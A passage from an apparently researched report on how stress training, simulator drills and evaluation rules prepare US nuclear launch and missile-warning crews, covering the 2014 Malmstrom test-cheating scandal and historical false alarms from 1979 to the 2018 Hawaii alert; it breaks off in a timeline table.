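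In a later test with a surprising scenario, the pilots who had trained in unpredictable sessions did better. Landman thinks this is because a surprised pilot has to drop one picture of the situation and form another, and the unpredictable sessions gave pilots practice in doing this. Landman concluded that such training helps pilots apply their skills to unexpected situations in flight, although both the training and the test took place in a simulator.

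This is probably the most useful of the professional studies for warning crews, whose hardest moment also comes when they have to work out what they are looking at. It suggests that crews should sometimes drill without knowing whether the session contains an attack, a test launch or a fault. The same applies to leaders. A president who knows that the exercise is about a large Russian attack doesn't have to work out what is happening, which would be the first task in a real alert.

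LaFollette and colleagues give another reason to think surprise matters. They had 241 young adults play six rounds of a computer game in which they gathered energy from suns and fought off zombies. For half the players, the rules stayed the same, so red suns, for example, were always the fastest. For the others, the meaning of the colours and sizes changed every 50 moves, with the current rules always on screen. Before each round, half the players in each version put a foot in ice water and did mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly experimenter in a white coat.

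This raised their heart rate and blood pressure but did not detectably change their scores. In the sixth round, half the players switched to the other version without warning, and their scores fell by about 0.39 points on a standardised scale relative to players who did not switch. The drop was largest among players who went from fixed rules to changing ones.

The change of rules hurt performance in the experiment, but the ice water didn't. If a real alert works the same way, a situation that departs from the pattern of the drills may endanger a well-drilled crew more than fear does. The experiment does not show that varied training is better, because the changing version was also harder. It also did not test stress training, since nobody learned any coping skills.

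### How long the benefit lasts

Most of these experiments tested people soon after training. The main exception is *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011), a study of 27 police officers. As in Oudejans's earlier study, being shot at with soap cartridges no longer made officers who had practised under fire less accurate. They still had this advantage in a retest four months later.

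Four months is a long time for this research, and the result is encouraging for crews who drill regularly. But the officers faced the same exercise and the same threat each time, so this is evidence that the benefit lasts, not that it carries over to new stress. The flight experiment showed transfer to a new stressor, but only minutes after training. Someone facing a nuclear alert would usually need a benefit that lasts and also carries over to unfamiliar stress.

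People can also retain procedures well if they practise them by hand. In a 1982 study, soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun made 65 per cent fewer errors eight weeks later than a control group. This fits Driskell and Mullen's finding that physical skills fade more slowly than others. Turning a launch key is more like reassembling a machine gun than questioning a general about radar data is, so missile crews, who drill most often, may also have the skills that last longest.

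A president might partly make up for rare exercises through mental practice, going through a task in the mind without doing it. Driskell and Johnston report that it works, although somewhat less well than physical practice. They think it may suit mental tasks, dangerous tasks and tasks that people seldom get to practise physically, and a nuclear decision is all three. A president could easily spare ten minutes a month to imagine the call. But nobody corrects mistakes made in mental practice, so a president could rehearse a misunderstanding for years.

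### Evidence from real danger

None of these experiments measured how people performed in a real emergency. The older evidence from war is mostly soldiers' own reports. During the Second World War, researchers asked American veterans of the fighting in Italy and North Africa what training they had lacked, and the most common answer was training under realistic battle conditions. A 1951 study of wartime aircrews found that those given information about air attacks in advance had milder stress reactions. Both findings are consistent with the experiments, but neither shows that trained people made better decisions.

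The closest recent attempt comes from the war in Ukraine. *Crawl, walk, run* (Nordstrand, Engen and Adler, 2026) describes a course that Norwegian and American military specialists developed and have given to Ukrainian combat medics and other troops since 2023. It takes 20 hours over about three days, and instructors then build the skills into a five-week medical course. Trainees learn to control their breathing and attention and to help a colleague who has frozen, then use these skills in increasingly stressful exercises.

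In one exercise, teams evacuate a field hospital under simulated artillery fire while an instructor measures their shouting with a phone. If the noise passes a threshold such as 75 decibels, the instructor can stop the exercise and remind them to breathe, communicate and decide what matters most. This is a cheap way to keep stress at a level where people still learn, and a command centre could easily copy it.

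Trainees became more confident that they could manage combat stress in themselves and others. Some then returned to the front, where they faced the sort of stress that no exercise can reproduce. But the evidence that they used the skills there is anecdotal and comes from people who helped create the course. Confidence is also a poor measure of performance, as the studies of surgeons and wrestlers showed.

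Airlines have an advantage because pilots survive most emergencies and can describe them. *Unraveling the Unexpected*, a study published in the journal *Human Factors* in May 2026, set out to identify the events pilots find most unexpected, how they manage them, and how training could improve. Nuclear forces could ask similar questions of crews who have handled false alarms, although much of their answers would be secret.

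### How far each reading gets

Optimists think that stress training teaches the general skill of keeping attention on the task while part of the mind worries about something else. Their evidence includes the 2001 experiments, in which the benefit persisted when the stressor or task changed, and the study of novice pilots, who practised with ice water and then performed better in flight. The results from Landman's pilots support a slightly different claim, that people can get better at handling surprise itself.

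Sceptics reply that the stress was mild, the delays were short and most of the skills were physical. The objection about mild stress is the strongest. McClernon and colleagues asked participants to rate their stress on a scale where ten was the most they could stand before asking to stop. A president could not ask to stop, and nobody knows whether a skill that works at five on that scale still works beyond ten. The objection about delay is also fair, although the police officers are a partial exception. The objection about physical skills is weaker, because Inzana's participants had to make decisions and Landman's pilots had to work out what was wrong.

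The police study is weaker evidence that the benefit carries over to unpractised stress than it seems, because the officers practised against the same threat they later faced. A sceptic who believes that training transfers only through identical elements, meaning features the two situations share, would have predicted the same result.

Some of the ability to stay on task probably carries over from one moderate stressor to another. There is much less reason to think that practice improves a judgement about whether to retaliate, because no study has tested anything like it. The table sets out the conditions that seem to favour transfer, some better supported than others, and whether a president's decision in a nuclear alert could meet them.

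| Condition that favours transfer | Could a president's decision meet it? |
|---|---|
| The cues and responses match those in training | Partly: the card, the menu of strikes and the form of the call can be the same |
| People know what they will feel and what will happen | Partly: staff can explain the procedure, but nobody has been through the real thing |
| Practice varies and comes with surprises | Yes, but only if the president takes part in several exercises |
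| Practice is recent | Yes, but only with regular refreshers |
| Practice includes the real source of stress | No: an exercise can copy the time pressure but not the stakes |
| People have some control over what happens | Very little: the president can choose a response but cannot stop the missiles |
| Feedback shows whether the answer was right | No, except for the procedure |
| Real cases show trainers what to improve | No: there has never been one |

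Police forces and airlines can meet all eight conditions at least in part, because their people regularly face real danger and trainers can learn from what went wrong. For a president, more exercises could meet some of the conditions, mostly those about the procedure, but no exercise can meet others, which are mostly about the decision. There is still reason to rehearse the procedure, because a president who doesn't have to puzzle over the card or the vocabulary has more of those few minutes to think.

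## How are launch and warning crews trained, and what do their drills test?

Launch and warning crews practise far more often than presidents do, so if practice helps in a nuclear alert, it should help them most. How much it helps depends on what the drills contain and what the instructors score. The Air Force publishes detailed rules for launch crews, but much less is public about warning crews, although their job needs more judgement.

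### From Vandenberg to the first alert

New launch officers begin at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, where a training squadron teaches them to operate the Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile. They then join one of three missile wings, in Montana, North Dakota or Wyoming. The course at Vandenberg does not have to cover every task, partly because of equipment limits, so the wings teach the rest.

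Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Training and Certification* (2025) sets the rules for this second stage. The wing teaches local procedures, codes and nuclear safety, and newcomers normally visit an underground launch control centre and a silo. They must also practise in a simulator before their first alert (a shift in a launch control centre), but the squadron commander decides how many sessions they need.

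Qualified officers continue to train in a simulator, the Missile Procedures Trainer. The minimum was 12 hours a quarter until December 2025, when the command raised it to 16 in a memorandum valid for one year. Unless the command has since renewed the change or added it to the permanent instruction, the minimum is 12 hours again. Under the memorandum, officers who fall short go into "No-Go" status unless their squadron commander waives the requirement.

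Nobody may do two sessions in one day or fit a quarter's hours into one week. Sessions normally last two to four hours, so sixteen hours a quarter means at least four sessions, or one about every three weeks if the squadron spreads them evenly. Research on overlearning suggests a similar refresher interval of three or four weeks.

### Inside the Missile Procedures Trainer

A standard session starts with an instructor-led discussion of the ideas the crew is about to use. The crew plans its shift and then works through a script of simulated messages, faults and emergencies. At least half of the required hours must go to realistic scenarios that the wing has standardised. Squadrons can write their own scripts for the rest and aim them at a crew's weak points.

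The simulators are physically realistic. The crew has a launch key, code documents and targeting papers, and each officer must open a sealed training authenticator at least once a year. Instructors cover the front of the authenticator with coloured film so that it matches the real one. To be certified, a simulator must be able to train at least 95 per cent of the crew's tasks and reproduce every known signal the weapon system can give.

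Psychological fidelity is lower, partly because safety precautions remind the crew that nothing is at stake. Staff mark simulated documents "For Training Use Only," store them away from the real ones, and keep the simulators physically separate from the live system. Data may pass from the live system to a simulator but never the other way, a sensible rule given that a test scenario caused the false alarm of 1979.

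When the simulator cannot produce an event, the evaluator may announce a "status card", read it aloud and lay it face up between the two officers. A card about smoke can test whether they know what to do, but it doesn't impair their sight or breathing. Air Force Global Strike Command says that realism is "a secondary consideration" to teaching concepts and procedures. That is defensible for people who are still learning, and Driskell and Johnston also thought moderate realism was enough.

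After the session, the crew reviews its performance, looks for the causes of its mistakes and works out how to avoid them. The instructor then adds an assessment. Crews also discuss one emergency topic a month. These discussions deliberately cover situations for which no checklist exists, and they are the main part of the published programme in which launch officers have to think about what to do without one.

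### What the evaluators score

Launch officers must requalify at least every 18 months. They take written exams and go through a simulator evaluation with at least seven types of event, while at least one evaluator per officer watches. Some evaluations are "no-notice", meaning the crew hears about them no more than 18 hours beforehand.

The grading rules are in Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Standardization and Evaluation* (2024). They date from 2023, and the June 2024 amendments were due to lapse after a year unless the command replaced them.

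| Skill | What evaluators look for |
|---|---|
| Speed | The crew finishes the most urgent tasks within set times, some of which leave the evaluator no discretion |
| Sequence | The crew uses the right checklist, without adding or skipping steps |
| Authentication | The crew handles codes properly and gives the correct response to each message |
| Fault handling | The crew responds correctly to faults in the silos, the control centre and the communications |
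| Priorities | The crew deals with the most important problem first and asks for help when overloaded |
| Teamwork | The two officers coordinate with each other and with other crews |

Some areas of the evaluation are critical, including nuclear safety and the actions that commit a missile to launch. An officer who fails in one of these, such as by missing a strict time limit during the launch steps, comes off alert duty until retraining and passing another evaluation. In less critical areas, evaluators can give a middle grade for work that is correct but unpolished.

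The rules are fairly lenient about mistakes that crews catch themselves. Evaluators can disregard a mistake that an officer corrects immediately. If a crew admits to an error that the evaluators missed, the evaluators cannot count it against the crew, which removes one of the best reasons for hiding a mistake.

Other rules make the evaluation fairer but less like a war. A script may contain no more than three simultaneous problems. Evaluators may not introduce an unrelated fault while the crew is doing its most urgent timed steps, or use one signal to hide another. If the simulator itself produces a distracting fault during those steps, the evaluator tells the crew to ignore it. In a real attack, faults could occur during such steps, and nobody would tell the crew which ones to ignore. Instructors can exceed some of these limits in training scripts, but the public rules don't show how often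 they do.

Evaluators score what a crew does in a drill, but they cannot score what it would do if it believed the order was real. A crew that hesitated because it could not accept that the message was real would simply look slow. A crew that turned its keys calmly because it knew they were connected to nothing could get the top rating. A good score is therefore strong evidence that officers know the procedure, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave in a war.

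The published rules don't specify how often the scripts include an order that the crew should reject, and many of the detailed standards are classified. The frequency matters because if nearly every order in the simulator is valid, the check becomes a formality and crews get little practice at stopping.

### Turning the keys at a real site

Twice a year, the Air Force runs a simulated electronic launch on the deployed missile force. Crews go through all the steps, including turning the keys, but the test stops just short of firing a missile. The main purpose is to test the actual equipment, so crews use that instead of a simulator.

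Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines Strategic Command's 2020 testing instruction, which the Nautilus Institute, the research group he directs, obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every necessary action within the time limit. Flight tests should also begin with an exercise launch order where feasible, so that they test the crew as well as the missile.

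Strategic Command uses the estimate to spot weaknesses and trends but leaves it out when calculating how likely a weapon is to reach its target. In Hayes's hypothetical example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and the crew receives and carries out the order 85 per cent of the time, so the chance that both go right is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. Hayes thinks leaving out the human part may give commanders and presidents false confidence. The real figures are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the omission changes the result.

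The estimate is also limited as a measure of training because it covers how reliably crews launch when they receive a valid order, but not how reliably they would refuse an invalid one.

Crews also know when a simulated launch is coming. Air Force Global Strike Command lists these launches among the events for which wings prepare special lessons. That preparation is sensible for a complicated test, but it means the test measures how crews perform when they have just studied, while a real order could come at any time.

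Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, who argued that a nuclear attack would change the communications network from minute to minute as aircraft moved, batteries failed and ground stations disappeared. Operators would have to improvise, and peacetime tests can't rehearse much improvisation without weakening the controls that prevent an unauthorised launch. This is a good reason not to put much trust in a single reliability figure. It matters less for the crew's checklist, which would stay the same as long as a readable order arrived.

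### What the Malmstrom scores measured

A 2014 scandal showed that officers can turn to cheating when a training score becomes too important. Investigators looking into suspected drug use by Air Force officers found test answers on the phones of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Officers there had been texting each other the answers to their monthly tests, possibly since November 2011.

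In the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James and Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, said that launch officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers felt they had to get 100. Commanders used the scores as the main, and sometimes the only, way to decide whom to promote. James thought the officers who cheated had done so to get a perfect score, not to pass, and called this "a very terrible irony", according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Air Force Officials Address Systemic Problems in ICBM Force*.

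The pressure also existed outside Malmstrom. Daniel Sharp, a lieutenant in another missile wing, told Michigan Public (2014) that colleagues would have treated him as "a D student" if he scored 90.

The unofficial standard was unreasonable. An officer with a 98 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 30-question test more than 99 per cent of the time but get a perfect score only about 55 per cent of the time. The chance of three perfect scores in the same month is about 16 per cent, so even this excellent officer would fall short in roughly five months out of six. The difference between that officer and one with a perfect month would be mostly luck, and officers who were given the answers would no longer depend on it.

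#### How many officers were involved

Sources give different totals because the investigation kept growing and they count different things. Air Force Global Strike Command first reported one officer who had shared answers, 16 who had received them and 17 who admitted knowing that material had been shared. The later figures come from the March briefing.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 34 | Officers in the first announcement, in January 2014 |
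| 92 | Officers under investigation later that month, for cheating or for knowing about it and keeping quiet |
| 79 | Officers against whom the formal investigation upheld the allegations, out of 88 cases it reviewed |
| 100 | Everyone implicated by 27 March 2014, including nine whom the investigation had cleared |
| 91 | Officers whose cases were with their commanders in March, while criminal investigators kept the other nine |

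The Observer-Reporter put the number of officers implicated at 91, which is also 100 minus the nine who were cleared. The best figure for proven involvement at the time of the report is 79, though it includes officers who knew about the cheating and said nothing. Wilson said Malmstrom had roughly 200 launch officers, so those 79 mean that about two in five were involved in some way.

Nobody knows for certain whether the cheating was confined to Malmstrom. Wilson said that he had asked every crew member in the force about it and that the evidence did not point to other bases. But investigators had found the Malmstrom cheating by searching phones in a drug case, which is a stronger test than asking people whether they have cheated, and they made no similar search elsewhere.

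#### Did the officers know their jobs?

Most of the officers knew the material, as far as a written test can show. The Air Force retested nearly the whole missile force, and 95.6 per cent of the 472 officers passed. *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that this was in line with historical averages. If many officers had needed stolen answers to pass, the rate should have dropped. This supports James's view that they cheated to get perfect scores, although the earlier averages may have included some results from cheating.

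Commanders used the tests to rank officers. The tests could still separate officers who knew the material from those who did not, but they could not rank the good ones. A passing grade had also become a less reliable sign of good performance. In 2013 the Air Force took 17 launch officers at Minot, in North Dakota, off duty after a grade in crew operations that Air Force Magazine (2014) described as poor but passing.

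The damage spread from the exams to the training. Wilson said that simulator sessions had turned into evaluations, so crews could no longer safely make mistakes in them. Fear of failure kept officers from admitting weaknesses. Some called a senior officer for permission before making decisions that belonged to a lieutenant or captain, a habit that leaves them poorly prepared to act when the phone lines are down.

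Wilson also pointed out that the missile force doesn't need perfect individuals, because it relies on teamwork and redundancy. Five crews serve each squadron, and two of them are enough to launch its missiles. Commanders were concentrating on each officer's written score, even though the system had been designed not to depend on individual performance.

### Did the changes last?

The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, and the wing commander resigned. Investigators made about 40 recommendations on testing, evaluation and leadership, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). The wings stopped recording individual scores and graded each test pass or fail. Wilson also promised to borrow from aviation by having crews memorise a few vital emergency steps, evaluating them about every year and a half, and observing them on a real alert.

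Much of this remains in the rules. The main written exam is now open-book, with at least 20 questions and a pass mark of 85 per cent, five percentage points lower than in 2014. Officers must know the vital emergency steps perfectly from memory. Evaluators record only a pass or a fail for the exam and for this recall test. Officers also take short tests after classroom training, and the December 2025 memorandum requires the wings to use the results to track trends without attributing them to individuals.

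One promise seems to have lapsed, since the basic requirements for requalifying an ordinary officer include exams and a simulator evaluation but no observed alert. Simulator evaluations still have three overall ratings, and Air Force Global Strike Command requires at least four top ratings for one of its excellence awards. The award is a much smaller incentive than promotion, but it could again put pressure on crews to get perfect results.

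There is less evidence about behaviour. Jared Nelson, who commanded a squadron at Minot, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cultural Change, 85 Feet Underground* that morale and performance had improved after the force moved away from constant inspections. But he was describing his own squadron, so he is not an independent witness. Blair, a former launch officer, told NPR (2014) that crews often felt like "orphans of the Air Force" because their mission had lost priority. New grading rules would not restore the mission's priority.

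The scoring reforms appear to have lasted on paper for at least a decade, but no independent review seems to have established whether the culture changed too, so their effect on conduct is unknown. One fairly easy way to find out would be to compare results on routine and surprise tests.

### Warning crews and their simulators

The crews that operate the warning satellites and radars now belong to the Space Force and train on different machines. The Standard Space Trainer simulates several kinds of space system with separate software for each, so crews with very different jobs can learn on the same basic equipment.

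Crews at Pituffik, a radar base in Greenland that the US military called Thule until 2023, watch for missiles coming over the Arctic. Their simulator can present anything from a faulty circuit to several missile launches at once. They need practice with both faults and attacks because their hardest task is telling one from the other.

In principle, instructors can score a warning crew on more than speed. They know what caused each signal, so they can check whether the crew identified it correctly, consulted a second source and stated a level of confidence that matched the evidence. But far less is public about how they grade these sessions than about how the Air Force grades launch crews. A programme that mainly rewarded prompt, correctly formatted reports would train warning crews to follow a checklist when their job requires judgement.

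### How much of this is stress training?

Stress exposure training has three phases. Trainees first learn about stress, then learn coping skills, and then practise under rising stress. The published programme for launch crews contains parts of the second and third phases but almost nothing of the first.

Launch officers' required topics include codes, safety, security and intelligence, but none covers how fear or overload affects attention. The closest is crew resource management, a course on teamwork and error that came from aviation, which officers take at Vandenberg and repeat at their wings. It probably touches on workload, but its stated aims are effectiveness, safety and fewer accidents.

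The programme does better on skills specific to the job. Officers practise setting priorities, working as a pair and asking for help, and they repeat the main procedures often enough to make them automatic. The rules don't mention breathing, attention control or other ways for officers to manage their reactions.

In the practice phase, crews work against the clock while evaluators watch, which must be stressful when a failure takes them off duty. But that stress comes from the evaluation, not from a plan to raise it step by step. Before 2014, officers were under the most pressure during written tests and got very little exposure to stress while handling a launch order.

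The launch programme mainly drills procedure, which is reasonable because the cues and responses would be nearly the same in a war. Inzana and colleagues found that a short briefing on what to expect reduced errors, and a wing could easily add one to its regular classroom sessions or monthly discussion of emergencies.

The simulators for warning crews could support all three phases of stress exposure training, but there is no public sign that the Space Force uses them that way. If it doesn't, the omission would matter more than it does for launch crews, because a warning crew has to weigh ambiguous evidence in about three minutes, by Blair's estimate. If stress narrows the crew's attention, it could miss the one reading that doesn't fit.

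### A simulator full of attacks

Simulators show crews far more attacks than they will ever see on duty, which can mislead them about what an alarm means. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks made when there is no attack. If half of 2,000 simulator runs are attacks, the sensor detects 990 of the 1,000 attacks and gives one false alarm in the other 1,000 runs. Since 990 of the 991 alarms are real, an alarm in the simulator is 99.9 per cent likely to mean an attack.

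Suppose the true chance of an attack at any one check on live duty is one in a million. In a billion checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so an alarm is now only about 0.1 per cent likely to be real. The sensor is as good as before, so the difference comes only from how rare attacks are.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real as *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm, *d* is the share of attacks that the sensor detects and *f* is its false alarm rate. The table applies the rule to three values of *p* and adds a second sensor with the same *d* and *f*, whose errors are independent of the first's.

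| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the simulator) | 99.9% | More than 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 (perhaps a severe crisis) | About 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (an ordinary night) | About 0.1% | About 50% |

The last column shows why the rule of dual phenomenology is so valuable. On an ordinary night, an alarm from a second source raises the probability that an attack is real from one in a thousand to about one in two, though even that may not settle the matter. The calculation works only if the two sources' errors are independent. If the same computer fault or stray test data feeds both displays, the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

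Besides the alarm, real warning crews can see how many missiles there seem to be and where they are heading, and they know whether a war is going on. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, which can change from day to day. Most of the launches that satellites detect are real but harmless, such as space launches and missile tests. Crews therefore have more to consider than in the example, but they still have to start from some idea of how likely an attack is, and they may get the wrong idea from their drills.

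A crew that trained mostly on attacks could learn to spend its three minutes counting missiles and stop looking for evidence against an attack, because nearly every warning in the simulator would turn out to be correct. If instructors treated a missed attack as a disaster and a false report as a minor error, the crew would learn to report high confidence quickly.

On live duty, a crew that has seen hundreds of alarms turn out to be harmless may be slow to believe a real one. This experience doesn't simply correct the bias from the simulator toward reporting attacks too readily, because a crew could learn a different habit in each setting.

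If drills matched the true rate of attacks, crews would practise for their whole careers without seeing one. Instructors could instead use the attack-heavy sessions to teach crews what an attack looks like, and tell them that the mix is artificial. They could run other sessions made up mostly of faults and harmless launches, with an occasional attack and no hint of which is coming. Landman's results with pilots suggest that this unpredictability would help.

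Crews could also practise stating how confident they are, and instructors could record what turned out to be true. After enough sessions, and with a correction for the artificial mix of scenarios, instructors would know whether one crew's "high confidence" means the same as another's. This would help a commander who has to brief the president within minutes.

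## What happened when crews faced a warning that seemed real?

False alarms are the nearest thing to a field test of whether warning crews' training would carry over to a nuclear attack, because nobody can stage one. Crews have also reported real missiles, many of them Iranian, that carried conventional warheads. Neither kind of case is a clean test, because there was no untrained crew to compare with, and the public record describes what crews did in much more detail than what they had practised.

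### Daily practice with harmless signals

After a run of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system. Their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, describes three levels of emergency call. Duty officers first hold a missile display conference to work out what a sensor has picked up. If the head of NORAD thinks there may be a threat, more senior officers join a threat assessment conference, and forces take early steps to survive an attack. The final level is the missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

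Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, or nearly seven a day, and another 147 to look into possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference. So the crews had constant practice at working out why real signals were harmless, but far less experience of a display that looked like a full-scale attack.

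### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a Soviet attack simulated by software in a computer test appeared on live displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects press reports that blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, and adds that NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be replicated.

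The simulated attack was convincing. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that, unlike earlier false warnings, it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. In a report to President Carter that accompanies Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the display had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A later posting by the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 missiles.

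Officers at SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors, and within a minute they noticed that the data did not match the display. The satellites were working but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. NORAD's own staff began to see the inconsistencies after about a minute. According to Brown, officials conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared. Both figures are well over the three minutes crews have to make their first report in Blair's timetable, although the crews had doubts much sooner.

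Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president on board. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says US bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he reported to the president within two weeks of the incident, though he had a reason to be reassuring.

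It is unclear how frightened the operators were. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, but NORAD officers later told Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. If the officers remembered correctly, the incident tested the crew's judgement more than their ability to work while afraid.

### An officer who did not follow the procedure

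Five weeks earlier, at four in the morning on 3 October, a radar on the West Coast had reported that a submarine-launched missile would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined a call about the report. In Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, he told Brzezinski that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the country's top military officer.

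The duty officer considered waking three senior officials but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was already passing. The radar had in fact picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. An officer who had learned to follow the checklist whatever happened would have woken the officials for nothing. But waiting for the predicted impact time is risky, because it uses up the minutes that everyone else would need if the missile were real.

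Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The phrase probably meant only that the radar was working properly, since NORAD gave its confidence in the system separately from its assessment of the threat in its reports the following March. Someone hearing the phrase for the first time could easily think it meant a missile was coming.

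### Two tests and a real launch

After November, NORAD barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data still got through twice in March 1980.

On 5 March, engineers were testing a new radar in California that was not yet in service, while a general watched from NORAD. Two simulations went well, but in a third the radar's computer classified one simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD. NORAD convened a missile display conference within about a minute. Staff recognised the mistake at once, and no forces reacted.

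The next day's test involved a warning satellite, and organisers had told all participants about it 72 hours ahead. Lights in the NORAD command post showed that a test was under way, and a telephone line linked everyone taking part. Someone at the satellite's ground station in Australia then put a switch in the wrong position, which sent out test data as real. Because of these precautions, everyone on the line immediately knew what had happened.

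About a week later, the Soviet Union launched real missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when trackers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft had begun to roll. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it.

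### The faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

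NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The lack of sensor detections had also exposed the error in November. The other two clues would have been little help then, because the simulated attack was realistic and the same data had gone to every screen.

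The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other procedures. The crew of the Pacific Command's airborne command post followed them and took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming, and according to the National Security Archive the plane stayed up for several hours.

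Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning reappeared. Some bomber crews started their engines again. This time officers determined that the warning was false without holding a threat assessment conference, and the president's command aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

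Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people had corrected the machine's error and no one had come close to starting a nuclear war. They were less happy about the confusion that followed, and asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack just after a burst of false data, and whether training gave them the right balance between checklists and judgement. A crew that has learned to treat nonsensical data as a sign of a fault could dismiss the first signs of a real attack, particularly if the equipment were failing at the same time.

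One false alarm almost reached the president. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the 3 June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and a chip that turns zeros into twos might produce a number such as 2,200.

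### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later said his main reason was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar, which would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

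Petrov was right that the warning was false, but the only independent check was radar, and its data came after he had decided. His main reason, that a real attack would involve many more missiles, would have misled him at NORAD in 1979, when the false warning showed a huge attack. It could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Little is known about what drills Petrov had done, so the case is better evidence of one person's judgement than of the effects of training.

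Accounts of what Petrov did next conflict. In a 2013 BBC interview that the AI Incident Database republished, he appears to have dismissed the alarm without reporting it, in breach of his instructions. In other accounts, he phoned his superiors to say it was false. The second version fits better with how the system worked, because the computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command and his superiors would have wanted an explanation.

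The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. At least three levels of command stood between his post and a decision to act, and others would have had a chance to spot the error. Soviet forces also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. In response to a warning alone, the leadership would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command that made a later launch possible. Petrov still deserves credit, because he couldn't be sure that anyone above him would catch the mistake.

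### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

In Hawaii, an exercise led an official to warn the public of an attack. The state's emergency management agency had been practising what to do if the military's Pacific Command phoned to report an incoming missile. In the drill, a colleague played Pacific Command, and warning officers responded with a test message to the federal emergency agency, FEMA. The agency had refined its checklist over months and often ran the drill without notice to make it more realistic.

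In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (2018), James Wiley, a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described what went wrong. The night supervisor deliberately ran the drill at the change of shift because responding would be hard then. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the outgoing shift and was not there to supervise.

The night supervisor then played a recording that did not follow the script. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used wording for a real alert, including "this is not a drill". Three warning officers heard it over a speakerphone. One later reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and believing the threat was real. The other two understood that it was a drill.

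| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night supervisor plays the recording |
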